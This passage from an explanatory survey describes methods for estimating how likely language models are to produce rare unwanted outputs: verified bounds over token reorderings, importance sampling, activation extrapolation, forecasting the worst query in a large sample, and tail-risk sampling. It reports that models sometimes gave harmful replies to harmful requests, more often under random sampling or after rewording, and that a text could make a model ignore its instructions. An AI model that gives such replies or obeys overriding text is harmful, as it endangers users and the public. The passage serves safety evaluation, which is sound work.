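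Stambler and colleagues tested this on a single-layer transformer, using fixed texts of up to 500 tokens and limiting the free text to reorderings of one passage. This class is narrow but far too large to search exhaustively, since even 20 different tokens have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. In several cases, they proved that no reordering could change the next token. In some of these the guarantee held as the model generated more text, but in others it failed after a few tokens.

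The method could in principle cover deeper transformers, but Stambler and colleagues say its bounds would be too loose to be useful. A fixed output is also not necessarily safe. For example, they suggest that an overwhelming text could make a model ignore its instructions.

### The probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton ask how likely a model is to give an unwanted output when its inputs come from a specified distribution. If this probability is above zero, some input produces the unwanted output. The worst case is just as bad when the probability is tiny, because someone could choose that input on purpose.

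One approach, importance sampling, uses gradients to draw more of the inputs that seem likely to cause the output being tested for, then corrects for the oversampling. If a text has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the original distribution and the tester draws it with probability 10⁻³, each success with that text counts as 10⁻⁵ instead of 1. The estimate is unbiased, but it is zero if the search finds no text that causes the output.

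The other approach is extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a bad input. The tester records the model's internal activations on ordinary texts, splits each text's activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 2¹⁶ texts, this gives 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. The estimate is biased if the two parts are not independent.

Extrapolation could in theory help where search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

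Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers, for single-token outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had measured these probabilities with 2³² samples, while each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ times. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't normally have. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero with small positive numbers.

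In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate it. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, just as eight successive one-in-ten chances give a probability of 10⁻⁸. It works with activations rather than texts, keeping those that bring the unwanted token closer to having the top score.

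The new method was less biased than extrapolation, but its errors varied more from one output to another. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it performed best on two of the three models and tied with extrapolation on the third. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation performed best because it tended to overestimate. The new method also shares a weakness with embedding search, since its fitted distribution can include activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of that distribution.

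### From a sample of queries to deployment

Jones and colleagues instead forecast the most dangerous query in a large random sample. For each query in a small sample, they estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities.

Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻³ among 1,000. The trend used to extrapolate multiplies the exponent by a constant for each tenfold increase in queries, and here that constant is three quarters. The next two exponents are −2.25 and −1.69, so the predicted highest probability is about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000.

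Most of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information used the probability of a fixed reply. Across all the tests, the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts covered samples up to 1,000 times the size of the original.

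This method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a user who adapts to the model. It also doesn't estimate the worst case over all text. A rising trend of this kind predicts a probability close to 1 for any model if it is extended far enough. Jones and colleagues think search makes different errors. It can find inputs too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common failures by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a local maximum.

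Randomness in a model's replies also makes its worst case harder to estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

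With so many replies, even rare mistakes by the judge can inflate the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The Olmo result suggests a much lower error rate, at most about 2 in 100,000 if mistakes are equally likely on every request. If the rate is similar for Llama, most of its 74.0% probably comes from replies that were actually harmful.

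Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, but over replies instead of inputs. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples whole replies by a different method and tests it on the readability of simple stories.

An accurate estimate for one request can still be far below the worst case over similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to bypass the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.
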